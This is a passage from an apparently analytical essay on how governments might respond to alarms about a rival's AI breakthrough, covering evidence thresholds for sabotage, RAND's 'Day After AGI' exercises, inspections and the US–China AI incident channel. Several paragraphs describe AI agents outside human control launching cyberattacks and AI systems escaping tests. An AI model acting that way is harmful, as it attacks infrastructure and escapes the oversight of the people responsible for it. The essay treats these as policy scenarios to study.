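| 5 | The rival, answering a private question, says the site is for cloud computing | 1 | 20% | Tighter security at home |
| 7 | Intercepted messages describe the same acceleration | 10 | 71% | Cyber sabotage |
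| 8 | Analysts find that the messages repeat the engineer's own presentation | 1.5 instead of 10 | 27% | Export measures |
| 10 | Stolen records show that the engineer relied on a faulty test | 0.1 | 4% | More collection |

An automatic trigger set at 70% would have started the sabotage in week 7, a week before analysts discovered that the two reports came from the same source. The government could avoid this mistake by requiring a separate team to trace every report to its source before anyone takes a step that can't be undone.

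If the stolen records had instead shown that the test was sound, with a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability in week 10 would have been about 65%. That would justify public disclosure but not sabotage. If the breakthrough was real, the rival would have gained ten weeks. This is tolerable if a takeoff lasts years, but could be disastrous if it lasts days.

Leaders may find it harder to withdraw a response than to add one, because withdrawing looks like admitting a mistake. They could give each response an end date. If an export restriction lapses after 90 days unless renewed, officials have to review the evidence again to keep it.

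### RAND's exercises

RAND, an American research organization, has used its "Day After AGI" role-playing exercises to study how officials might handle such a crisis. The exercises imitate a meeting of the president's senior national security advisers, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes their format. Ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, take part for two hours without preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis and answers questions, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss options and recommend one to the president, then do the same after the crisis has developed further.

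The Two Moonshots scenario is the closest to a breakthrough alarm. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, summarizes six runs of it. Players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for government support and claimed to have passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

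The players questioned these claims because they recognized that both China's schedule and the American company's request rested on technical assumptions they would have to judge. Their doubt was sensible, since an intelligence report can be right that a government has ordered a breakthrough in 12 months but contain little evidence about whether its engineers can deliver one.

Players often recommended investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations. Some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

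How much time players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required skipping the government's normal procedures. The players most likely to act on an alarm were therefore also the most willing to skip steps that might show it was false. Players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first state's advantage would last.

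RAND's series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise, which Rich Girven listed with Robot Insurgency among the subjects of future reports. He described AGI policy as "still largely speculative".

Smith and colleagues report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, each with different players, for a total of 40 to 64 people if every run was the usual size. In the first turn, the United States suffered a massive cyberattack that it struggled to attribute. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The real attack on Hugging Face in 2026 followed a similar course on a much smaller scale.

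These exercises are better at showing what officials would want to know than what they would do. Players faced no consequences, and a two-hour game leaves no time for weeks of checking. People who join a game called "Day After AGI" expect a breakthrough, so they may believe an alarm more readily than they would at work. All the roles in these runs were American, so the results don't show how Chinese officials would respond. RAND uses the games to explore a poorly understood problem, and says it needs many more runs before it can judge which policies are best.

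### Declarations, inspections and notifications

An agreement with the rival could help the agency rule out some false alarms. In the earlier example, the agency flags 21 sites, and only one is the secret AI project. Suppose the rival declares its data centres and factories under the agreement, and inspectors confirm that 18 of the flagged sites are innocent. That leaves the agency three sites to concentrate on, and the chance that each is the project rises from 5% to 33%.

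A rival could also declare the secret project as an ordinary data centre. Inspectors would then have to find out what its computers were doing, for example by measuring their power draw. MAIM's supporters want the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state that expects sabotage may refuse to declare anything, because attackers could use a list of its data centres to choose targets.

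Inspections prevent a mistaken attack only if officials believe the results. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no weapons stockpiles in almost four months, but the United States invaded anyway.

Notifications can prevent a state from mistaking a planned event for an attack. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. For AI, states could agree to announce very large training runs, or to report quickly when an AI system escapes from a test. These notices must reach the people who watch for attacks, as the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch showed.

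A crisis channel lets a government ask its rival about an alarm before acting on it, but the rival may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused.

### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promising it "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

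Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first exchange took place during trade talks that month. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". UDN, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next exchange. By early December, there seems to have been no public announcement that the meeting had taken place or that either side had postponed it. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen in mid-November, but at a summit separate from the exchange that Bessent's and He Lifeng's teams were preparing.

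The channel's usefulness will depend on details that neither side has published. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

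A channel for incidents works better for accidents than for secret breakthroughs. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could send records for Chinese investigators to compare with their own. If Washington asked whether a Chinese laboratory had achieved a decisive result, Beijing would probably deny it either way, so Washington could learn little from the denial unless it could check it.

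The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules could prevent some accidents, but they would not reveal a system that a state never meant to release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Governments should therefore not count on inspections to resolve an alarm any time soon.

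### Making a late response less costly

A government can also prepare so that it loses less if a rival gets ahead. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy, inspired by developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes and to keep leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

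The players in Robot Insurgency wanted similar preparations, including secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. Unlike sabotage, these would still be useful if the alarm were false.

Resilience lowers L, the loss from a breakthrough, in the rule for acting. If it halved L in the table of responses, from 100 to 50, a breakthrough would have to be twice as likely to justify each response. The threshold for export measures would rise from 25% to 50%. The threshold for cyber sabotage would rise to 140%, which is impossible, so no alarm could justify it. The government could then wait for better evidence, because responding late would do less harm than attacking.

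A state that makes its AI industry more resilient might also alarm its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat the hardening of data centres as a possible sign of belligerence. The state could reduce the risk of alarm by announcing its plans and by starting with power grids and hospitals, which have obvious reasons to be protected.

The main objection is that resilience may not be enough against a decisive lead. If a rival's AI systems did a decade of research in a year, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, they might invent new weapons faster than anyone could build defences. L would then stay close to 100, and strong enough evidence could still justify sabotage. If Fearon is right about disarming strikes, nuclear deterrence would limit the loss even then, though a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure could do enormous damage.

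Resilience would help most against a rival that was only months ahead or not ahead at all. But backup power systems and new defences can take years to build, so a government that starts when the alarm arrives will get little protection from them.
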